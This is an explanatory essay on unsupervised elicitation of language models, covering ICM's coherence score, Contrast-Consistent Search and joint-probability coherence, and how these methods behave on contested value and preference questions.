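# Whether contested human preferences have one coherent answer that can be elicited from a language model

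## Eliciting preferences from a model without human labels

Unsupervised elicitation trains a language model on answers the model itself supplies, without people labeling any of them right or wrong. Researchers use it on questions of fact and mathematics, and also on questions of value, such as which of two replies is better, whether an act is wrong, or what a government ought to do. Questions of fact have correct answers, but when people disagree because they value different things, it is much less clear what the method finds or whether it would find the same thing if run again.

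*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) has a model compare pairs of replies without showing it any human answers. The paper uses about two thousand comparisons built from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with pairs of replies. In one, a user asks an assistant to design a sudoku puzzle of medium difficulty. Response A is a cheerful note that the puzzle is done and attached. Response B explains that a sudoku has 81 squares in a 9-by-9 grid and gives some first steps for filling them in. The model then labels the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" as True or False.

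The model is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant. It fills a blank by assigning probabilities to "True" and "False" as the next word. The word it fills in is the item's label. Each item here compares two replies, so its label is a preference judgment. A labeling assigns a label to every item in the set, so n True/False items have 2ⁿ possible labelings.

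Researchers grade a labeling by comparing it with gold labels, the answers that a benchmark counts as correct. For solutions to mathematics problems, Wen and colleagues checked both the final answer and the intermediate steps, so the gold labels record whether a solution is right. Their gold labels for the Alpaca replies instead record the majority preference of four people.

The usual reason for doing without human labels is that people are poor judges of hard tasks. A model that learns from flawed demonstrations copies the flaws. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that training on human ratings can produce false claims that people rate highly. They expect this problem to get worse as models move into domains that people cannot check. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language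 Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) note that good labels for moral judgment are scarce and that annotators disagree.

These reasons are less compatible than they seem. When a person marks a difficult proof wrongly, there is still a right mark, and a method that doesn't use human labels might recover it. But when annotators disagree over a moral judgment, perhaps none of them is mistaken. Removing the annotators doesn't remove their disagreement, because the base model learned from text written by people on every side of it.

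Eliciting preferences without human labels still involves human influence. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. People also choose the question. For example, somebody decided that the sudoku item should mention help and harm rather than brevity. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short companion account of their method, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that developers still need a human-written task description or constitution, because the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

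### The score

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), scores labelings by how coherent they are and searches for one with a high score.

The main part of the score is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model every other item with its label, and read off the probability that the model assigns to the hidden label. Do this for each item in turn and add up the logarithms:

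predictability(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled items)

Here D is the labeled set, xᵢ is the text of item i and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the highest possible score is 0. A label to which the model assigns probability 0.9 contributes about −0.11, and one at 0.5 contributes about −0.69. The sum is high when the labels seem to apply a single idea, such as "this reply is more helpful", that the model can infer from some items and use to predict the labels of the rest.

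Predictability alone has a cheap solution. Mark every item True, and every label becomes easy to guess from the others. To block this, ICM adds consistency constraints, logical rules that forbid some combinations of labels. Wen and colleagues use very simple ones. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be True, and neither can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The full score is

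U(D) = α × predictability(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts contradictions and α sets how much predictability weighs against them. (The wording in the original paper is ambiguous: it describes the quantity inside I(D) as checking whether two labels are consistent, which would make the score fall as the labeling improved. But ICM's repair step runs for as long as I(D) is above zero, and Alizadeh and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on contradictory labels, so I(D) has to be a count of contradictions.) A coherent labeling, then, is one that breaks no constraint and scores high on mutual predictability.

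A large α makes the penalty for contradictions weak. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. The published formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order, so a contradiction lowers the score by 2 points. At α = 50, raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to about 0.52 adds the same 2 points. Wen and colleagues report that maximizing U(D) alone still leaves many contradictions in the labels, so they repair contradictions directly during the search.

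Mutual predictability measures how strongly the labels support one another, which is not quite the same as the probability of the whole labeling. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the first label on its own, the second given the first, the third given both, and so on. Qiu and colleagues base their definition of coherence on this chain, and describe ICM as optimizing a "bidirectional" variant, in which each label is conditioned on all the others. The two measures can differ with only two items. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to both labels being True and a 10% probability to both being False. Both-True is then nine times as probable as both-False, but each label is certain given the other in either case, so both labelings have a mutual predictability of zero, the maximum. Mutual predictability may therefore differ little between two labelings whose labels strongly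 support one another, even when the model assigns one a much higher probability.

### The search

A thousand True/False items have about 10³⁰¹ possible labelings, too many to check. ICM instead builds one labeling piece by piece, using a procedure modeled on simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck on one that is better only than those close to it.

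1. Pick 8 items, label them at random, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another item. It may be a new one or one that already has a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. New items that share a constraint with an item already in the set get a much higher chance of selection, for example a hundred times higher.
3. Give the item whichever label the model considers more probable in light of all the other labels.
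4. Repair contradictions. For a contradictory pair, try every permitted combination of the two labels and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If it rose, keep the change. If it changed by some amount Δ that is zero or negative, keep the change anyway with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise discard it. Then go back to step 2.

T is the "temperature". It starts at 10 and falls during the search, reaching about 1.3 by the thousandth step with the published settings. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to a new label, the published formula adds 50 × log 0.9, or about −5.3, to the score, unless the label also makes the others easier to predict. The search would accept that loss about 59% of the time at the first step, but less than 2% of the time at the thousandth. Late in the run, it can therefore reject even a fairly confident label that doesn't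 make the others easier to predict. Wen and colleagues also observe that a large α makes the search reject new labels often.

Developers can fine-tune the base model on the finished labeling, which means continuing its training with the labels as targets, or they can put the labeled items in a prompt as examples for the model to follow. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, use the labeled items as prompt examples. They run the search from several random seeds and keep the highest-scoring result, because different runs can produce different labelings.

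It is uncertain how well ICM works when other researchers use it. On the original benchmarks it roughly matched training on gold labels, but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had trouble reproducing this with the official code. On the Alpaca pairs, their label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 items, even though the original team had confirmed their settings. They also found that ICM needs a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the number of items, and that simpler label-free methods nearly matched gold labels on several of the same tasks. One such method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as examples for the next. In the comments under the forum announcement of ICM, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, an initially enthusiastic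 reader later added that follow-up work by researchers they were mentoring had raised doubts that mutual predictability is the main reason ICM works. These findings bear on whether ICM is the best method, but the simpler methods raise the same question about contested values because they also take their answers from the base model's expectations. Shrivastava and colleagues tested them only on items that they treated as having an objective right answer.

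### Four statements about lying and unit tests

Wen and colleagues give a small example of the score, and it repays some attention because it is about values. There are four items:

- x₁: lying is more harmless than honesty
- x₂: honesty is more harmless than lying
- x₃: hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- x₄: writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

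(Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program. Hacking them means making them pass without making the program work.) The constraints require x₁ and x₂ to get opposite labels, and likewise x₃ and x₄. Four of the 16 possible labelings satisfy both constraints.

Wen and colleagues give no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose that within each labeling the model assigns every label the same probability given the other three, and let α = 50.

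| Labels of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

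With these numbers, the contradictory all-True labeling scores best of the five, and only the repair step excludes it. I(D) is zero for all four labelings that obey the constraints, so predictability alone determines which of them scores best. In that labeling, honesty and correct code are the more harmless options, and it is the one Wen and colleagues say should win. They say this is because, on the model's understanding of harmlessness, x₂ and x₄ predict each other, and both being True is more likely than both being False.

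Someone who accepts the labeling False, True, True, False believes that lying does more harm than honesty and that hacking unit tests does less harm than writing correct code. These views are odd together but don't contradict each other. The person might think that lies hurt people and that a few faked tests in a hobby project hurt nobody. ICM ranks the labeling low because the model assigns a low probability to the combination. Few people would defend this combination, so nothing seems lost, but the example doesn't show what happens when the model assigns a low probability to a combination that a great many people hold.

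Wen and colleagues tested a deliberately extreme case of this. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, labeled pairs of poems accordingly, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. They describe the preference as not salient to the model, where salience is how readily a base model uses a concept to sort examples without being told which one to use. A preference for sun poems is coherent, but it isn't the concept the model uses to judge which poem is better.

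### What "unique" could mean

Whether a set of value questions has one coherent labeling for ICM to find depends on which of three claims we mean. It is easy to argue for one of them and think we have established another.

*Rule uniqueness* is the claim that only one labeling obeys the consistency constraints. *Score uniqueness* is the claim that, for a given model, prompt and set of items, one labeling scores higher than all others. *Convergence* is the much stronger claim that the labeling would be the same for every prompt, every run of the search and every person.

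Wen and colleagues include an arithmetic item, a proposed solution to a problem about ten boxes of pencils. In the solution, 5 × 8 = 40 pencils went to friends, another 10 make 50, and 50 divided among ten boxes is 5 per box. Mahbub and colleagues, by contrast, give a political question as an example of a survey item, "Should the government do more to reduce inequality?", with the answers Yes and No.

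ICM's own constraints forbid calling both "5" and "6" correct in the pencil question, and they could also forbid accepting both Yes and No in the inequality question, but they don't determine which answer to keep in either case. For the pencils, adding the rules of arithmetic would leave only "5". No further rule of logic will settle the inequality question, because Yes and No each belong to a value profile, a pattern of answers that a person or group gives across many value questions, and each profile can be free of contradiction.

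Exact ties between scores should be rare, so for a fixed model, prompt and set of items, one labeling will nearly always score highest, whether the items concern inequality or pencils. That is not evidence that the question had one right answer, and the model's confidence is only weak evidence. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, hoping that label-free methods would give firm scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. The methods they tested, which included bootstrapping but not ICM itself, were about as confident on the politics as on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is artificial, but the result suggests that a firm answer should not be treated as a sign that only one answer was available.

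The clearest difference between the two items is whether people's answers converge. Two people who disagree about the pencils can do the sum again, and one of them will find a mistake. The inequality item is a contested question, meaning that informed people answer it differently because they value different things. A YouGov (2026) poll in the United States in January asked a similar question, whether the federal government should pursue policies to reduce the wealth gap between the richest and poorest Americans. Overall, 59% said it should and 21% said it should not. Democrats favored such policies 83% to 7%, while Republicans narrowly opposed them, 40% to 38%.

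A benchmark that takes the most common answer as its gold label would therefore record Yes for the country, Yes for Democrats and, by two points, No for Republicans. Mahbub and colleagues use such majority labels, one for each persona (the person or group whose views the prompt asks the model to represent). Once the prompt names a persona, the item is partly factual again, because a survey can measure what most Republicans say. If the prompt names nobody, ICM still returns a Yes or a No, but neither its constraints nor its score indicates whose answer that is.

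## How many labelings the consistency rules allow

In the example about lying and unit tests, the consistency constraints cut 16 possible labelings to four. Each pair of opposite claims had four possible labelings, and the rule that "A over B" excludes "B over A" left two of them. Pairs that share no options do not restrict one another, so the numbers multiply: k separate pairs have 4ᵏ labelings, and 2ᵏ of them obey the rule. Ten pairs leave 1,024 labelings, and a thousand pairs leave about 10³⁰¹. (This assumes that one claim in each pair must be True. Read literally, ICM's rule only forbids calling both True. Someone who finds A and B equally good could call both False, and then 3ᵏ labelings remain.)

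When the pairs overlap, transitivity can rule out more labelings. It requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. ICM doesn't use this rule, but it is the natural one to add. Suppose a town can spend a sum on a hospital, a school or a tax cut. There are three comparisons and eight ways to answer them. Transitivity rules out two of the eight: the cycle in which the hospital beats the school, the school beats the tax cut and the tax cut beats the hospital, and the reverse cycle. The other six are the 3! ways of ranking three options. In general, n options have n(n − 1)/2 comparisons and n! strict rankings.

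| Options | Comparisons | Labelings with one winner per comparison | Labelings that are also transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 |

With ten options, transitivity rules out all but about one in ten million labelings, which still leaves more than 3.5 million. The rule is useful because a person can settle all 45 comparisons by answering 22 well-chosen ones, but someone still has to provide those 22 answers.

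### Reversing every preference

If a labeling obeys both rules, so does the labeling with every label flipped. Each comparison still has exactly one winner, and the reversed ranking is still a ranking. The permitted labelings therefore come in pairs, so their number is even, and the two rules can never leave exactly one, however many items the set contains. For example, if the rules permit a labeling that puts honesty above lying and correct code above hacked tests, they also permit the opposite value system, which puts lying above honesty and hacked tests above correct code.

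For factual questions, the rule is instead that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. Suppose three proposed solutions to the pencil problem give 5, 6 and 8. Four labelings obey the rule: each answer can be the only True one, or all three can be False. Ten such questions have 4¹⁰ permitted labelings, about a million. Flipping the labels usually breaks the rule, because one True and two False become two True and one False, so the mirror-image problem does not arise in the same form. But only one of the permitted labelings is correct, so for mathematics too, the choice among them has to depend on something other than ICM's rules.

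### Contrast-Consistent Search

An earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relied on logical rules much more heavily than ICM does. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features inside a language model share, so searching for something consistent might find knowledge stored in the model. CCS ignores the model's output and uses its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text.

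1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from the first and the average of all the "No" texts from the second, so that the final word no longer separates them.
3. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

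The training minimizes this loss, averaged over the questions:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second pushes one of them toward zero, which discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. A probe that assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" has a loss of 0.01. One that assigns 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that assigns 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

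Swapping the first probe's answers, so that "Yes" gets 0.1 and "No" gets 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.01. A probe that classifies cats as mammals therefore has the same loss as one that classifies them as non-mammals, which is the mirror-image problem in another setting. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not determine which direction means "true". In their tests they scored both readings and kept the more accurate one, which requires gold labels. Scored this way, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels.

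The CCS paper also proposes a way to tell which group is True without labels. If CCS puts two statements in opposite groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. The group that contains this combined claim is therefore the False group. This works in principle because the rule for "and" no longer holds if True and False are swapped. The method is less helpful for preferences. Someone who ranks lying above honesty and hacked tests above correct code will also accept the conjunction of those two opinions. The test can establish which label means "True", but it can't choose between that person's values and the opposite ones, because both pass.

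### A theorem about arbitrary features

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the difficulty goes well beyond direction. Let h be any feature that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be the correct answer, or whether the question contains the letter q. Build a probe with

p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because h is either 0 or 1 and so either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h. For n questions there are 2ⁿ such features, the same count as for separate preference pairs, and all of them fit perfectly.

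Real probes output numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and a second theorem covers them. You can flip any trained probe's answers on whichever questions you choose, without changing its loss, by replacing p with 1 − p on both texts of those questions. The quantity inside the first square only changes sign, so its square stays the same. For the second term, Farquhar and colleagues use the squared minimum of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no), because the original term favors low outputs for no good reason. The replacement only reorders those four numbers, so their minimum stays the same too.

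The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple linear probe can express them. CCS might still have found truth in practice if truth happened to be the easiest consistent feature to learn, which is a question for experiments.

### What the probes found

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS on three models, along with two standard statistical methods that use no logical rule: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

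In one experiment, every prompt asked whether a movie review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance. PCA, k-means and a substantial share of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word, with 100% accuracy. A probe that gave every Banana prompt a high number would have a large loss, because both versions of the question would get the same number. The probe in the theorem avoids this by responding to a combination, for example by giving a high number to "positive" with Shed and "negative" with Banana. The effect was weaker on a topic-classification dataset, where PCA and k-means still mostly found the right answers, and in an instruction-tuned model.

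Inserting stray words into a dataset is unrealistic, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. In each prompt, the researchers introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then randomly described her as thinking the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. With the instruction-trained model, the researchers had to state her view about five times to get a clear effect. They concede that the probe may not represent Alice's beliefs at all, since it would behave the same way if it only detected whether the word attributed to her matched the proposed answer.

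A third version removed the matching word. Alice now answered questions about the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who always avoided the answer "Company". Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on those texts while doing well on the rest. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, as did all the methods on the instruction-trained model. This is weaker evidence than the banana result, but it is closer to the case of values because the probes picked up a point of view from a description of the person who held it.

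The wording of the prompt mattered even with no distraction added. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that asked for literal, carefully researched answers and another that attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt did worse than the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other two models. A developer with gold labels could pick the prompt that scores best, but there is no principled way to choose without them.

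The logical rule seems to have contributed little even where CCS worked. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. In the original tests by Burns and colleagues, a PCA variant scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

Later work has made distracting features easier to handle but has not removed them. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes clusters of similar activations separately to weaken irrelevant features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts CCS as an eigenvalue problem whose eigenvalues give an impression of how well a dataset isolates a single feature. A researcher could use them as a warning that several features are competing, but would still have to decide which one was wanted. Canavan and colleagues tried the clustering idea on part of their tests and report that it did not change their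 conclusions. They also used public statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked for correctness, every unsupervised method except ensembles of PCA probes, including bootstrapping, matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods with stricter consistency rules to have the same trouble. Features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help a model predict internet text, and a sensible person's beliefs are consistent too. On a factual question, Alice's opinion can be called a distraction because the review is the target, but on a contested question her opinions are one value profile among many, and it is unclear what the probe should find instead.

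### What mutual predictability adds

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS. They write that many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency, so they add mutual predictability. Their results partly support this approach. They compared ICM with CCS, using the best layer and the better direction for CCS. ICM reached 77.0% against 67.0% for CCS on the mathematics problems, 90.9% against 63.0% on TruthfulQA, and 68.0% against 53.0% on the Alpaca preference comparisons.

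Adding mutual predictability rules out most of the 2ⁿ labelings in the theorem. Nearly all of them follow no pattern, so a model that sees some of the labels cannot guess the rest. The labelings that follow a pattern remain, including several of Farquhar and colleagues' distractions. A model could easily infer from examples that prompts ending in "Banana" are True. It could also infer that the labels follow Alice's opinions, or those of a political party.

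Wen and colleagues also ran ICM without the logical rules to test how much they contribute. On TruthfulQA the results were only moderately worse, because the search rarely collapsed into giving every item the same label, but on Alpaca it almost always did. They conclude that ICM succeeds mainly because of mutual predictability, and that dropping the rules makes collapse more likely but often leaves the best runs just as good. They suggest that mutual predictability may enforce subtler, probabilistic kinds of consistency that simple logical checks would miss.

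So the asymmetry rule matters most on the preference task, but all it does there is exclude a labeling that ranks nothing.

### Would richer rules leave only one?

ICM's rules are very weak, and stronger ones might do better. The best-known candidates are the axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s for choices between gambles. They include transitivity and independence. Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. Someone who prefers the hospital to the school must also prefer a coin toss between the hospital and the tax cut to one between the school and the tax cut.

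Anyone whose preferences obey all the axioms chooses as if they assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest average utility. Conversely, every assignment of numbers to outcomes yields preferences that obey the axioms. Multiplying all the numbers by −1 reverses every preference without breaking any axiom.

The axioms allow more possibilities than a plain ranking does, because they apply to more questions. Suppose two people both rank the hospital first, the school second and the tax cut last. For both, the hospital has utility 1 and the tax cut has utility 0, but the school has utility 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other. If they are offered a choice between the school for certain and a coin toss between the hospital and the tax cut, the first person takes the school and the second takes the coin toss. Both are coherent, and every utility for the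 school between 0 and 1 gives a different coherent set of preferences.

Such axioms can't pick a winner because they refer to options A, B and C without specifying what the letters stand for. If a ranking satisfies them, then swapping two options throughout, say the hospital and the tax cut, produces another ranking that satisfies them. Repeated swaps can turn any strict ranking into any other, so a rule that mentions no particular option must permit either all n! strict rankings of n options or none of them.

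This argument doesn't apply to rules that link principles to cases, because those rules depend on what the sentences mean. Suppose the principle is "breaking a promise is always wrong" and the case is "it is wrong to break a lunch date to help an injured stranger". Anyone who accepts the principle must accept the verdict on the case, which excludes one of the four labelings. With ten cases under the principle, accepting it settles all ten, and rejecting it leaves 2¹⁰ ways of judging them, so 1,025 of the 2,048 labelings survive. If there is only the original case, but also a rival principle that implies the opposite verdict, "one must always help an injured stranger", four of the eight labelings survive. The links rule out holding both principles but don't determine which one to give up.

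Links can also vary in strength. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, Huntsman (2025) uses language models to judge how consistent claims are with one another, then builds a graph whose links have weights from −1 (conflict) to 1 (support). A program then divides the claims into an accepted set and a rejected set. The coherence of a division is minus the sum of the weights on links between the two sets, so separating claims that conflict raises it. In one of his examples, claims a and b each conflict with claim c at −1, so separating them from c gives a coherence of 2, whether one accepts a and b and rejects c or the reverse. To break the tie, somebody has to favor at least one claim from the outset.

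Richer consistency rules can rule out many labelings when some answers are fixed at the start. If everyone agrees that it is right to abandon a lunch date to help an injured stranger, they must reject the principle that breaking a promise is always wrong, along with every principle that implies it. Much moral argument works this way, and it can bring people to agree on a new question when they already agree on enough old ones. On the inequality question, people disagree about which answers to hold fixed. One person may start by believing that people are entitled to what they earn, and another that nobody should be poor in a rich country, and each can adjust the rest of their views to fit. ICM receives no fixed answers from people, so any starting point has to come from the probabilities that the base model learned from its training text.

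## What makes one consistent labeling win

When the consistency rules allow many labelings, the base model's predictions determine which one scores highest. A model trained to predict text learns which opinions tend to appear together. For example, people who write in favor of higher taxes on the rich often also write in favor of more public housing, although neither position logically implies the other. If most labels in a set follow that pattern, the model can predict the rest, which raises the score.

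Such expectations can outweigh the prompt. When Canavan and colleagues used prompts about factual correctness, their label-free methods mostly followed political leaning instead. Similarly, on comments from news sites, most of the methods did well with prompts about toxicity but badly with prompts about a competing feature, because toxicity was more salient.

### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu and colleagues give these expectations a mathematical form. They define the coherence of a labeling as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all its answers together:

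coherence = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

Here y₁ is the answer to the first question, y₂ is the answer to the second, and the vertical bar means "given". The order of the questions should make no difference, because the product of these probabilities is the joint probability whichever question comes first. A real language model's predictions shift when the examples in its prompt are reordered, so the definition fits it only approximately. Qiu and colleagues do not establish how large the error is.

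The most coherent labeling is also the one with the shortest description in a code built from the model's probabilities. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for something of probability p, so a labeling with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A hundred coin flips take 100 bits, but a hundred answers that follow a party's platform may take far fewer, because after the first few the model can predict most of the rest.

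A labeling that is short in one model's code may be long in another's, so the choice of model can determine which consistent labeling wins. Qiu and colleagues suggest using this by maximizing coherence under a plain pretrained model to get truthful answers, and under a model with safety training to get answers that fit the values it was trained toward.

They also compared kinds of model in a small experiment. Qwen3 models of several sizes scored eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions, and they checked whether higher coherence went with a higher rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between models' replies. The trend with size was most favorable for base models and least favorable for chat models. This is weak evidence about truth because LMArena ratings record which replies people like.

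Joint probability carries information that separate probabilities lack. In another experiment by Qiu and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions and deliberately misleading ones to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored how probable they were. The misleading solutions were more probable when scored one at a time, but the honest ones gained more probability when the solutions in a group were scored together. The researchers think this is because a misleading argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with work on related problems. It is uncertain whether the result would hold for unintentional mistakes.

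The same preference for answers that fit together can favor an unpopular answer when nothing is false. In a toy example from the same paper, a model has these expectations about the sauces a person uses on burgers and on fries:

| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

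In this example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers, 35% mustard and 35% something else. The figures for fries are the same, with ketchup in place of mustard. Mayonnaise is not the most common choice for either food, yet mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, with a probability of 0.30 (1.74 bits), compared with 0.175 (2.51 bits) for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. This is because everyone who chooses mayonnaise for one food also chooses it for the other, while the remaining 70% of people divide evenly among four combinations.

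Mutual predictability gives the same winner here, because each mayonnaise answer is certain given the other, while mustard and ketchup each have a probability of only 0.5 given the other.

The result depends on how finely the questions divide the answers. Suppose a survey asked only "Do you use mayonnaise?" for each food. Answering "No" to both would have a joint probability of 0.70 and answering "Yes" to both would have 0.30, so the mayonnaise users' answers would lose. The two labelings would tie on mutual predictability, as in the earlier example with two labels.

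### How a uniform minority can win

A group whose members answer alike gains a bigger advantage as the number of questions grows. In an invented example, not taken from Qiu and colleagues, Group A is 60% of the population, and its members answer Yes to each question with probability 0.85. Group B is the other 40%, and its members answer No with probability 0.95. Within each group, a person's answers to different questions are independent. On any single question, 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 53% of people answer Yes, so a poll would find a Yes majority on every question.

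The probability that a randomly drawn person answers Yes to all n questions is

0.6 × 0.85ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.05ⁿ

and the probability that they answer No to all of them is

0.6 × 0.15ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.95ⁿ

Labelings that mix Yes and No are always less probable than the better of these two.

| Questions | Joint probability, all Yes | Joint probability, all No | Each Yes, given the others | Each No, given the others |
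|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.375 | 0.820 | 0.797 |
| 3 | 0.369 | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.921 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0.326 | 0.850 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.239 | 0.850 | 0.950 |

All-Yes has the higher joint probability for up to three questions, and all-No has the higher one for four or more. With ten questions, all-No is about twice as probable. This happens because Group B's greater uniformity counts again with every question, while Group A's larger size enters the calculation only once, as the factor 0.6.

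Mutual predictability, which uses the last two columns, switches to all-No at three questions. After nine No answers, the respondent is almost certainly in Group B, so the model gives a tenth No a probability of 0.95, almost regardless of how rare Group B is. The sequential sum does depend on Group B's size, because its first few terms use lower probabilities (0.47 for the first No, 0.80 for the second and 0.92 for the third). Over many questions, the two sums for all-No differ by about 1.3 bits, which is −log₂ of Group B's share, 0.4.

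So with many questions, mutual predictability does not depend on the size of the groups. If Group B were only 5% of the population, all-No would still win on mutual predictability with four or more questions. It would need 27 questions to win on joint probability.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures should pick similar labelings when there are many questions, because one more answer then barely changes the model's predictions. In this example, the measures do eventually pick the same winner. But if members of both groups gave their group's usual answer with probability 0.9, joint probability would favor the larger group however many questions there were, while mutual predictability would approach a tie as questions were added.

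The winning labeling, which is the most coherent one, agrees with a randomly drawn person on only 47% of the questions. Taking the majority answer to each question would give 53%. Both figures are low, but a developer who wanted to agree with as many people as possible would do better with the majority answers.

All-No wins outright only because the search looks for the single best labeling. If complete labelings were drawn at random in proportion to their joint probability, 24% would be all-No, 12% would be all-Yes and the rest would be mixed. Qiu and colleagues move between sampling and maximizing by raising every joint probability to a power β and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At β = 1 the odds of all-No against all-Yes are about 2 to 1, and at β = 10 they are about 1,200 to 1. In their theory, a simple form of bootstrapping that samples one answer at a time, with the earlier answers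 in the prompt, matches the β = 1 case. Such a method could preserve some of the disagreement that ICM removes.

This calculation makes two idealizing assumptions. The first is that the model reproduces the population as a mixture, so that after a run of No answers it predicts like a member of Group B. A base model might instead treat the labels as results from a series of polls and predict Yes throughout. The second is that the search finds the highest-scoring labeling.

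There is some evidence that real models can drift toward one minority pattern. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. Over 2,048 rounds, the model answered each question again with the other answers in view. The scientific answers moved toward the style of the emotional ones, which changed little. An answer about photosynthesis came to include the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe the setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results. The experiment also measured style rather than opinion, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it operates on values.

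### What the accuracy theorem promises

Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem that links coherence to accuracy, which might seem to rule out a winner that most people disagree with. It concerns a method that has N questions with known answers and many more without. The method chooses the labeling that gets the largest share of the known answers right, after subtracting a penalty:

penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

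L is the labeling's description length in bits, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Without the penalty, the method could fit the known answers perfectly with an arbitrary labeling that fails everywhere else.

When there is one true labeling, a simpler result in the same paper gives a concrete guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen labeling has an accuracy of at least

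1 − √[(4L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

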